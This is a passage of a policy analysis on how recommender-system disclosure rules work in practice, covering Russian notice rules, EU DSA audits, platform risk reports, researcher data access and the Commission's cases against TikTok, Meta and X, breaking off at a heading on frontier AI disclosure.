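The Russian legal scholars Savchenko and Semyonov (2024) argue in *Features of Providing Information Using Recommender Systems* that a notice saying only that a site uses recommendation technology does little to protect users. They want services to say which data they use as well, and suggest letting users forbid the use of certain data about themselves. The recommendation rules already have to list the types of data, so the first proposal would help mainly by moving that list closer to the notice. The second would give users a choice that the current article of the law does not.

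Savchenko and Semyonov also say algorithmic transparency is becoming a form of state control over site owners. The article's broad ban makes that plausible. mv.legal expected the ban to cover breaches of any legal requirement, and possibly of ethical principles for AI. A company that can't tell which recommendations officials will consider unlawful has a reason to remove anything doubtful, particularly if a stop order would harm its business far more than losing the posts would.

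It is unknown how far Russian companies have done this, and the state had other ways to influence them before 2023. In 2023, pzapiska pointed out that the published rules of the news services Dzen and Novosti do not mention that state media get priority in their results. Roskomnadzor is not known to have objected publicly to this omission, which suggests that helping users understand why they see particular news may not be a priority for the regulator.

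The law's clearest effect so far is that large companies published documents within days, and the 2026 fines may get smaller ones to do the same. The law also formally gives Roskomnadzor considerable power over content, at least against Russian companies, but there is no public evidence that the agency has used it.

*Ethic Guidelines for Applying Recommender Technologies* (2024), a voluntary supplement to Russia's AI Code of Ethics, recommends practices for developing and configuring recommendation algorithms. The notice and the published rules leave these design choices to the company.

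## Risk reports and independent audits in the EU

Very large platforms in the EU have to examine the design of their feeds every year and report what harm it may cause. An outside auditor then checks whether they have complied with the DSA. Auditors have a legal right to the platform's data, so they could check things that a published explanation doesn't settle, such as whether the off-switch stops profiling. But in the first two rounds of audits, they mostly checked procedures and documents.

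### The yearly cycle

1. The platform assesses the systemic risks that its service may cause, from the spread of illegal content to harm to elections, public health and children. It has to consider how its recommender systems influence those risks (Article 34).
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, which can include changing a recommender (Article 35).
3. It hires and pays an independent auditor. The auditor's opinion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and comes with recommendations if it isn't fully positive (Article 37).
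4. Within a month, the platform answers the recommendations in an audit implementation report.
5. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform publishes the risk report, the measures, the audit and its answer. It may remove confidential information first (Article 42).

The standard form for responding to an audit has a section where platforms can explain why they won't follow a recommendation, and platforms use it. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), however, describes corrective measures as obligatory once an auditor finds a deficiency.

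Companies publish their risk assessments after the audit, so the public reads them long after they were written. The first assessments were due in August 2023. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) dates the published reports of eight social media platforms to between August 2024 and January 2025, and the platforms' feeds had probably changed many times by then.

Regulators see more than the public does. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit by the British accountancy firm BDO, is meant to be used only by X, the European Commission and the regulator in X's home country, Ireland. The public version leaves out the names of some of the documents BDO relied on.

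An audit's overall verdict is not very informative, because a single negative opinion makes the whole audit negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 audits published in late 2025. Nineteen were negative overall, although 79% of the opinions on individual obligations were positive. KPMG audits TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audits look.

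### Platforms write the definitions

The DSA doesn't define several of the terms that auditors have to apply to recommender systems. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, collected the definitions that platforms supplied for the first round:

| Platform | "Main parameters" | "Directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals" | Removed from the public version |
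| Pinterest | Those "most significant in determining" recommendations | First shown as a pop-up where the ranking happens, and one click away |
| Snapchat | "Primary factors determining output" | Available to "all users" |

A control buried four menus deep could meet Snapchat's definition of accessibility and fail Pinterest's. YouTube and X left "main parameters" undefined.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), based on a reading of most of the 19 reports from the first round, found auditors very reluctant to interpret the law. When the accountancy firm EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of each article as its criterion and added Meta's own definition where there was one. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation by EY.

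EY concluded that Facebook's control for choosing a feed was directly and easily accessible, and it did not object that the app kept resetting the user's choice. The Amsterdam judge later ruled against Meta on both points, although the menu had probably changed little between the audit and the ruling. The judge based the ruling on the resets on Article 25, which EY had left out of its audit because the Commission was investigating Meta under that article.

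EY could still be right about the menu, but readers of the audit would learn only that Facebook met a standard Meta had helped write.

### How auditors tested the controls

Chapman and *Beyond the Checkbox* describe what the auditors did to check whether users could change their recommendations:

| Service | Auditor | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Inspected the service, its system card and a sample of changes, apparently from a desk |
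| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Pinterest | EY | Read code and model documentation to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | EY | Picked recommenders from a list and checked whether Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| X | FTI Consulting | Planned substantive tests but could not carry them out for lack of audit resources |
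| TikTok | KPMG | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender |

Chapman warns that the value of an audit depends on which firm conducts it. Inconsistency within a firm may be a further problem, since the table shows that EY used four different methods for four of its clients.

YouTube's audit had the most convincing test, but even that test was weak because EY reported that users' choices influenced the recommendations without saying by how much. A setting could pass by replacing two videos in a hundred or by emptying the home page, as EDRi later found a YouTube setting did.

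A better test would use simulated users, as *Beyond the Checkbox* proposes. An auditor could set up several accounts that follow the same people, have some watch only football and others only cookery, and then turn profiling off on all of them. Feeds always vary a little, so two football accounts might, hypothetically, share 90 of their first 100 recommendations. If a football account and a cookery account share only 40, the recommender is probably still using what they watched, but if they share 88, turning profiling off probably works.

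According to Holznagel, EY inspected the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender, which outsiders can't do, and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. This is direct evidence that the published list was accurate, but it doesn't show whether YouTube had explained how much each parameter counts.

Elsewhere in the same report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel reads these statements as the auditors giving up. That seems right, since the risk that an algorithm will fail to work as intended is a reason to test it.

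### Fewer negative opinions

*Beyond the Checkbox* found that in the first round of audits, auditors who admitted they could not test something tended to give negative opinions, while claims with little supporting evidence passed. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it acknowledged such limits. EY faced comparable difficulties but gave YouTube, Facebook and Instagram positive assessments. TikTok's auditor may have been more candid, but a reader could easily conclude that TikTok's controls were worse.

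Across all services, between 13% and 25% of the first-round opinions on each part of Articles 27 and 38 were negative, but none were negative in the second round. The table gives KPMG's figures for that round, with the opinions on risk assessment for comparison.

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the main parameters (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
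| Give the most significant criteria and reasons for their importance (27.2) | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users choose among feeds easily (27.3) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a non-profiled feed (38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider recommenders and other causes of risk (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

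The improvement on Articles 27 and 38 could reflect better products, better paperwork or more lenient auditors. KPMG attributes the earlier negative opinions on Article 27 to insufficient controls, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. A company can fix those without changing anything a user sees. KPMG also reports that many platforms still gave too little detail on how they weigh their parameters, which is close to the core of what Article 27(2) requires. Oddly, three-quarters of them nevertheless received a clean positive opinion on that paragraph.

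One of the reversals on Article 27(2) came from X, which had changed its auditor. The first round covered only 19 services, so each opinion changes the result by about five percentage points, and X accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the drop.

### X from one audit to the next

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, worked from March to August 2024. Its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), was unusually critical.

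| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the main parameters (27.1) | Positive | Positive |
| Give the most significant criteria and reasons for their importance (27.2) | **Negative** | Positive |
| Let users choose among feeds easily (27.3) | Positive | Positive |
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | Positive with comments | No opinion |
| Consider recommenders and other causes of risk (34.2) | **Negative** | No opinion |
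| Reduce the risks (35.1) | **Negative** | No opinion |

On Article 27(2), FTI found that X's terms did not adequately explain the main parameters and that the information on a separate policy page was not clear or complete enough. It recommended adding specific criteria and their relative importance to the terms. X had published numerical weights in its code release a year earlier, so a company can evidently give programmers more detail than the law requires while still failing to give other users the explanation it does require.

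A year later BDO gave a positive opinion after questioning X and reading its public documentation. BDO accepted that X's terms only link to the explanation, and its entry on this obligation doesn't mention FTI's finding or any rewriting of the text. X may have improved the page, or BDO may have applied a lower standard. Comparing archived copies of the page from both years would show which is more likely.

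The audit findings on the option to turn off profiling are more encouraging. FTI found that X offered this option for every recommender except the one that orders conversations. X added the missing option shortly before the audit ended, too late for FTI to test it properly. The timing suggests that the audit prompted the change, though FTI doesn't say so, and the Commission was also investigating X at the time. For its 2025 tests of how easily users can choose a feed, BDO names only the "For You" and "Following" tabs of the home timeline.

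FTI's negative opinions on systemic risk concerned the design of the feed. FTI wanted X to assess each recommender separately, measure how well it works and monitor the risks it creates. It also objected to how X treated "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, explains that X counted the policy only as a protection. FTI expected X to also consider that leaving such posts up might increase the risk.

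X refused to implement these recommendations. According to Albert, X cited the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to give opinions on matters under investigation. So BDO gave no opinion on ten obligations, including the three on risk in the table.

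X (2025) wrote in a summary of its 2025 risk assessment that the assessment also addresses its recommender systems. BDO didn't say whether X now assesses each of them, as FTI wanted. BDO made no recommendations, so X (2025) planned no measures in its reply.

X did act on some of FTI's simpler findings. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) records that in August 2024, within weeks of the audit finding, it fixed a broken link on a contact page where EU users and authorities had struggled to find the right form. X declined a recommendation to enforce its rules in the same way for all accounts, including those with large followings, arguing that context matters. It also refused to act on the findings about the ranking itself, and then said nothing more about them.

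X had set up a compliance department that reported to its chief executive, as the DSA requires, but FTI found that the department had trouble asserting its authority and needed more influence over decisions. A written risk assessment is unlikely to change a product if the people responsible for the assessment can't stop a harmful feature.

### What the risk reports leave out

No study seems to have counted how often the published assessments name recommender design as a cause of risk, how often they give data or test results, or how many of the listed measures are new. A count would need care because the assessments have no official method. *When Transparency Falls Short* found that every platform it examined reported risk in its own way, apart from Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner.

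The date of each measure would be particularly important. For example, Meta's main chronological feeds may be older than its DSA duties. If so, listing them as a measure against risk would be accurate but would not show what the assessment had changed.

The available studies are qualitative and broadly agree that the reports contain little information about design. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) credits YouTube with considering whether its features could contribute to addiction in children. YouTube's assessment mentions tools that limit screen time, but not whether they reduce the risk. That omission seems to matter because, according to documents from American lawsuits, TikTok's own teams thought such tools would have little effect on harmful use by minors.

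The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared the EU reports with court documents and found that Meta and TikTok had studied how recommenders and notifications prolong use, but rarely disclosed this research in their risk assessments, which dealt mainly with harmful content. Internal Meta records, made public through litigation, showed that Instagram's suggestions of accounts to follow had included adult groomers for nearly 2 million minors over three months in 2023. The comparison is strong evidence that Meta's and TikTok's assessments omitted relevant knowledge, though the companies may have given regulators more in confidence.

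The second set of reports, from November 2025, doesn't seem to have been much better. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by two civil society organisations, found no substantive change in how the services approached risks to elections and public debate. EPD adds that platforms still hadn't released indicators that would let outsiders check whether the measures work, and that recommender systems were especially hard to assess. KPMG was more positive about the same year, finding that most services now had a general framework for assessing risk, though they still needed to link their measures to something measurable. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can have an orderly process for assessing risk without producing evidence that its measures work.

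An assessment can still have consequences when it leaves something out, and an omission is easier to prove than harm from a feed. In its case against TikTok, the Commission has objected that the company did not adequately assess how its addictive features could harm users, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

### Criticism and replies

The most obvious objection is that the platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* warns of "audit capture", in which an auditor who depends on a client judges it leniently, and mentions rotating auditors or publicly funded ones as alternatives. The DSA has some safeguards, such as requiring FTI to declare that its fee did not depend on the result and that its team had not worked for X in the previous 12 months. But auditors still have an incentive to please the platform so that it hires them again. Of the 19 services in the first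 round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second, and X's change followed the harshest report. Rotation would help only if someone other than the platform picked the replacement.

Auditors justify giving no opinion on matters under investigation by saying that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that Article 37 doesn't allow auditors to skip an obligation for this reason, and that an investigation makes an independent view more useful. Auditors could simply do what FTI did in its report, which was to give its opinions and state that they did not prejudge any official proceedings. X agreed with BDO, noting that the missing evidence was beyond X's control and that X had processes for every obligation under investigation.

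According to Albert, the Commission had not formally said by December 2025 whether auditors may withhold opinions in this way. If they may, a platform under investigation for its feed can go for years without an independent opinion on that feed.

The lack of common standards is harder to blame on any one party. The Commission's 2023 regulation on audits requires relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but leaves much of the method to the auditor. It requires tests of an algorithm only where the auditor has reasonable doubts. Holznagel argues that leaks, press reports and research on recommenders already give any auditor such doubts. But EY noted that many obligations needed the platform's own definitions because the law is ambiguous, and BDO called identifying systemic risks inherently judgmental. *Beyond the Checkbox* accepts that rigid standards could suit some platforms badly. In September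 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit* still described the literature on standards and processes for DSA compliance as underdeveloped.

Standards for a few terms would help auditors a lot. If the Commission specified that a user's choice of feed must remain in place after the app is closed, any auditor could check this on a phone in a minute. Auditors can also choose to judge design without waiting for guidance. In the second round, an auditor gave one platform a negative opinion under Article 25 for endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

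Even the lenient audits have shown the public some of the ways companies interpret the law. Holznagel learned from Facebook's audit that Meta interprets "without undue delay" in the rules on complaints as 72 hours. Meta counted a user as posting illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Critics can dispute these numbers, but the same reports contain no comparable ones for ranking.

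The third round covers 2025–26 and has a wider scope. In Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, KPMG staff expected it to include voluntary commitments on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. Auditors can also use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which cover recommender systems. Earlier rounds appeared in late November and early December, and KPMG published its comparison of the second in January, so a comparable count for the third is unlikely before early 2027.

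## Data access and enforcement in the EU: from information to changed products

Platforms write their own risk reports, and auditors have mostly checked the procedures behind them. The DSA lets regulators go further by demanding internal data and explanations that the public never sees. Researchers have also been able to apply for internal data since October 2025. The European Commission has used its powers in many cases, a few of which ended with a changed product. No case is yet known to have changed how a feed ranks posts.

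### What regulators can demand

Under Article 40, the Commission and the regulator in a very large platform's home country can each require the platform to provide the data needed to check its compliance with the DSA, and to explain how its recommender works. Under Article 67, the Commission can request information from a company by simple request or by formal decision. It can fine the company for a misleading answer in either case, but for not answering only if it asked by formal decision. Article 69 lets officials inspect a company's offices and have staff explain the algorithms, and Article 72 gives officials access to databases and algorithms for longer-term monitoring.

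The European Commission mostly uses its DSA powers to request information. It sent about 100 requests in 2024 and opened nine formal proceedings, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission's list of its main DSA actions, updated on 24 July 2026, shows that every company facing proceedings had first received at least one request, except the owner of the pornography site XNXX. The list includes no on-site inspections.

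On 2 October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for information about their recommender systems. By July 2026 YouTube had received five requests for information on various subjects but had not faced any proceedings. The Commission opened a new case against TikTok in December 2024 and one against Snapchat in March 2026, but no public information links either case to the companies' answers.

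The Commission went further with X. On 17 January 2025 it ordered X to preserve documents, demanded information by formal decision, and asked for access to some of X's APIs, the interfaces software uses to request data from a platform. A year later it opened an investigation into X's recommender systems and its AI chatbot, Grok.

The findings of an open investigation stay confidential, Virkkunen wrote on the Commission's behalf in *Parliamentary question* (2025). Outsiders cannot know whether YouTube told the Commission the exact weight of every signal in its ranking or replied in generalities.

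### Two routes for researchers

The DSA gives researchers separate rights to access public and internal data. These rights apply only to very large platforms and search engines (European Commission, 2025).

| | Public data (Article 40(12)) | Internal data (Article 40(4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts and view counts that anyone can see | Users' reports of posts |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's home country |
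| Open since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Known applications | 46 in an independent tracker | 49 by 19 May 2026 |
| Approved | 20 | Nobody had obtained data by 20 May 2026 |
| Refused | 14 | At least one |

TikTok approved 11 of 13 applications for public data and X rejected 11 of 23, according to the DSA40 Collaboratory, a German initiative. These figures appear in Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a repost of a July 2026 Wired article. Notes from a March 2026 talk on snurb.info, a media scholar's blog, give X's rejection rate as about three-quarters. Both figures could be right if the second excludes undecided applications, since 11 rejections out of 15 decisions would be 73%. Researchers report their own cases to the Collaboratory's tracker, so these rates may not be typical.

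Getting internal data takes longer. The European Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules under the DSA, for this purpose in July 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the platform's home country.
2. The regulator in the platform's home country checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs them to study a systemic risk.
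3. If it is satisfied, it formally requests the data from the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets.
4. The researcher analyses the data under the agreed conditions and publishes the results.

The delegated act, published on EUR-Lex, requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, because researchers can hardly ask for a ranking log without knowing that it exists. The catalogues don't have to be complete, so researchers may also request unlisted data.

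Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe an early refusal. Their team applied to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. The team had not proved that they were researchers, because their documents were in a language the regulator doesn't accept. They had also not sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted.

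Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for part of this, and much of the regulators' guidance was still unpublished. But they now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Researchers at smaller institutions may not have that help. The work also falls heavily on Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because 16 of the 25 services on the Commission's July 2026 list are based in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages applicants to go through their own country's regulator first, though Coimisiún na Meán still makes the final decision.

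Regulators had received 49 applications by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applications covered risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quotes a Commission official who said no researcher had yet obtained access. No finding about a recommender seems to have come from data obtained through this route since. The lack of findings is weak evidence about the route's eventual value, because a project that began in the spring would probably still be under way.

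### What the research tools leave out

Permission to use a platform's research tool doesn't guarantee access to everything its feed shows. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test that used automated accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to the accounts, then requested the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research tools.

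Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because their authors had too few followers. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. The rate was roughly double for political content. Some of the missing posts already had millions of views.

Gaps like these can distort a study of ranking. Suppose a feed shows 100 political and 100 other videos, and 40% of the political ones and 20% of the others then disappear. A researcher using the official tool would find 60 political videos out of 140 and conclude that 43% of the feed was political, although the true figure was 50%. (These figures are invented.)

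The tools also leave out information about the posts they do supply. TikTok sends a web browser 186 data fields but gives researchers only 32 of them, and Meta gives researchers 100 of the 236 fields it sends for a single Instagram post. Many of the missing fields concern the platform's own decisions, including labels that show whether it has pushed a post down. These fields would be among the most useful for explaining a ranking.

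Researchers found these gaps by collecting data themselves, which platforms have often tried to prevent. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that some platforms hinted at legal action against researchers and campaign groups. Most of what outsiders know about feeds comes from test accounts, browser extensions and leaks, none of which requires a platform to approve a research application.

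### The Commission's cases

The table lists the Commission's main actions on recommendation and transparency as of early December 2026. The third column gives the duties at issue, whether or not the Commission has found a breach.

| Action | Known source of information | Duty | Status | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, April 2024 | A new feature, then demands for information | Assess and reduce risks (34, 35) | Closed, August 2024 | **Feature withdrawn from the EU** |
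| Questions to YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, October 2024 | Demands for information | No breach alleged | No published outcome | None known |
| Measures on X's recommender, January 2025 | Demands for documents and API access in an open case | Assess and reduce risks (34, 35) | Open; widened in January 2026 | None known |
| Researcher access at Meta and TikTok, October 2025 | Original trigger unclear; earlier demands for information | Public data for researchers (40(12)) | Preliminary findings; no final decision listed by July 2026 | None known |
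| Decision against X, December 2025 | Monitoring or outside sources, then demands for information | Deceptive design (25), advertising archive (39), researcher access (40(12)) | €120 million fine; X's plan accepted in July 2026 | Better archive and researcher access promised by mid-January 2027 |
| TikTok's addictive design, February 2026 | Original trigger unclear; earlier demands for information | Assess and reduce risks (34, 35) | Preliminary findings | None known |
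| Meta's addictive design, July 2026 | Risk reports, internal data, answers to questions, published research, experts | Assess and reduce risks (34, 35) | Preliminary findings | None known |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes", November 2026 | Risk reports, internal documents, official tests | Assess and reduce risks (34, 35) | Preliminary findings | None known |

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can read the Commission's evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

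The information that first prompted a case is often hard to identify. Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, explains that the Commission may open an investigation because of its own monitoring or information from other reliable sources. In its announcements, the Commission usually lists the evidence without saying which item prompted the case or mattered most.

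### How risk reports became evidence

The November 2026 findings against TikTok are the best example of mandated disclosure contributing to a case about ranking. The Commission objected that the more a user engages with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar videos in a row.

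TikTok had itself described this risk in its 2025 risk report, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. TikTok called the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepted that repeated viewing can harm wellbeing even if each video follows the rules. It rated the broader category that includes this risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

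Isola points out that the evidence for the lower rating doesn't match the risk being rated. TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules, but its main safeguard against rabbit holes is to space out similar videos that the rules allow. It could remove every forbidden video and still show someone one permitted video after another on the same sad theme. The report didn't include how many similar videos TikTok allows in a row, and its measure of the user controls was how many people had adopted them, not whether they worked.

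The case began in February 2024, so the 2025 report can't have started it. But the report made the case easier to argue, because the DSA requires platforms to assess their risks properly, and TikTok could hardly say it had been unaware of this one. The Commission also obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. It concluded that TikTok's spacing of similar videos was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had seen unwanted topics come back in much the same way in their test accounts.

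Martin reports that an official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". If so, a complete list of TikTok's ranking weights would have added little. The Commission mainly needed to know what people saw and what TikTok knew about it.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that the Commission's findings closely echo two Amnesty International studies. Amnesty published the first in November 2023, three months before the Commission opened its case. That study may have influenced the Commission, though the published accounts don't indicate whether the Commission relied on it. Amnesty didn't need special access to show what TikTok recommended. Internal documents could add evidence of what the company had known and tested.

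When TikTok introduced changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users, according to Bloomberg's account of a TikTok review, which Martin cites. Internal data on that group would be especially useful, because comparing those users with everyone else could show how much the changes helped. The Commission can demand such data, but it isn't publicly known whether it did so in this case.

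The case against Meta also rests partly on comparing its reports with its records. The European Commission objects in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta disregarded available information about how much time minors spend on the apps at night. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to notice this. A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram is still open.

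In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Leaving Grok out could itself be a breach. X might answer that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that it is either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the reports. The case was still open on 3 December 2026.

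### What changed, and what caused it

The quickest change involved TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the points scheme without first assessing its risks, and questioned the company on 17 April 2024. Five days later it opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures, which are emergency orders issued before a final decision. TikTok suspended the scheme within two days, and on 5 August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

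Because TikTok had a duty to assess risks before launch, the Commission could check compliance within days, without first proving that the feature was addictive. But the timing suggests that the threat of an order made TikTok act. The public explanation of how TikTok ranks videos doesn't seem to have played any part. The reward scheme was also easy to remove, whereas the For You feed is TikTok's main product.

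LinkedIn changed its advertising, though not the order of its feed, without facing proceedings. The Commission sent it questions in March 2024, and by June LinkedIn had announced that advertisers could no longer target EU users by their membership of LinkedIn groups. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, and group membership can reveal such data. The questions may have prompted the change, but they worked because they were backed by this ban.

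X's €120 million fine led it to promise more disclosure. The Commission attributed €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the full decision confirms platforms may not use prices to restrict research. X had charged $5,000 a month for one level of commercial access. It has now promised free access and faster handling of applications, and will stop banning eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public data automatically). It could still block them by technical means, and it hasn't said how much data it will supply.

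The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 even though the board of national regulators considered it insufficient, particularly the proposed audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. As with Douyin's website in China, disclosure followed official pressure. If X keeps its promises, researchers will see more of the feed, but the feed need not change.

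In 2026, X cut the weight its ranking gave to a reply and published far more code. The Commission's investigation, which was open at the time, may have contributed, but Nikita Bier explained the changes to replies by citing what X already knew. Without X's internal records, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

The Commission now wants larger changes to feeds. According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), it has told TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement. If the companies agree, the legal duty to reduce risks and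 the threat of a fine will have forced the changes, though the risk reports and internal data will have helped to identify the problem.

American litigation may produce some of these changes first. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for teenagers in the United States, as part of a settlement worth billions of dollars that still needed court approval. American lawsuits have also made internal documents public, so compelled disclosure matters there too, but it comes from court procedure rather than a law about recommender systems. If Meta later introduces the same limits in Europe, the settlement could be as much of a cause as the Commission's findings.

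Investigations can also lead to new laws. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. If the provision passes, information gathered from TikTok would also affect its competitors' feeds.

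### Why the cases take so long

The dates on the Commission's own list and the November 2026 findings suggest that most cases take about two years or more, although Virkkunen has called the Commission's enforcement "swift and decisive".

| Company | Proceedings opened | Latest main step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
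| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary findings, July 2026 | 26 months |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 33 months |

Many observers suspect that American political pressure has slowed enforcement. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale enforcement back, and The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) notes fierce attacks on the DSA in the United States. This pressure may well have affected which cases the Commission opened or how strictly it judged X's plan. It explains the general pace less well, because TikTok and AliExpress have Chinese parent companies and their cases took at least as long as X's. Fabbri adds that the Commission has imposed large fines on Apple and Meta under another EU law, the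 Digital Markets Act, despite the same pressure.

Legal caution fits the dates better. The DSA doesn't prohibit feeds from using viewing time, so the Commission has to argue that a "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measure against addiction would require a different design. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis for the findings against Meta as contestable. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to tell a company that its feed is unlawful and wait for the company to propose a new one, since platforms could easily challenge a design prescribed by the Commission on technical grounds.

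Companies have also gone to court over much smaller matters. By early 2025, Meta, TikTok and Google had filed five cases over the fees they pay for DSA supervision, according to Euronews. In October 2026, X lost a challenge to how Ireland's regulator handles users' complaints, reports The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). If the Commission expects every decision to be challenged in court, it has good reason to spend an extra year on the evidence.

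Some of the delay may come from a lack of expertise. The Commission hired 51 people for DSA work in 2024, and its August 2025 tender for a study of how people use recommenders suggests it still lacked some basic knowledge. Officials told Martin they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, almost as long as the rabbit-hole case against TikTok has lasted.

The open rabbit-hole investigation into Meta will help show which explanation is right. The Commission now has tests, experts and a legal argument it can reuse. If the lack of these was the main obstacle, findings against Meta should follow fairly quickly. A long wait would suggest legal caution or political pressure, though Facebook's and Instagram's feeds may also be harder to test than TikTok's.

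## What the record implies for disclosure rules on frontier AI

The EU and several American states now apply similar disclosure requirements to the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the longer record on recommender systems is useful where the two cases are alike. One difference is that a frontier model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas a feed affects people only once a service shows it to them.

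### What developers must now disclose

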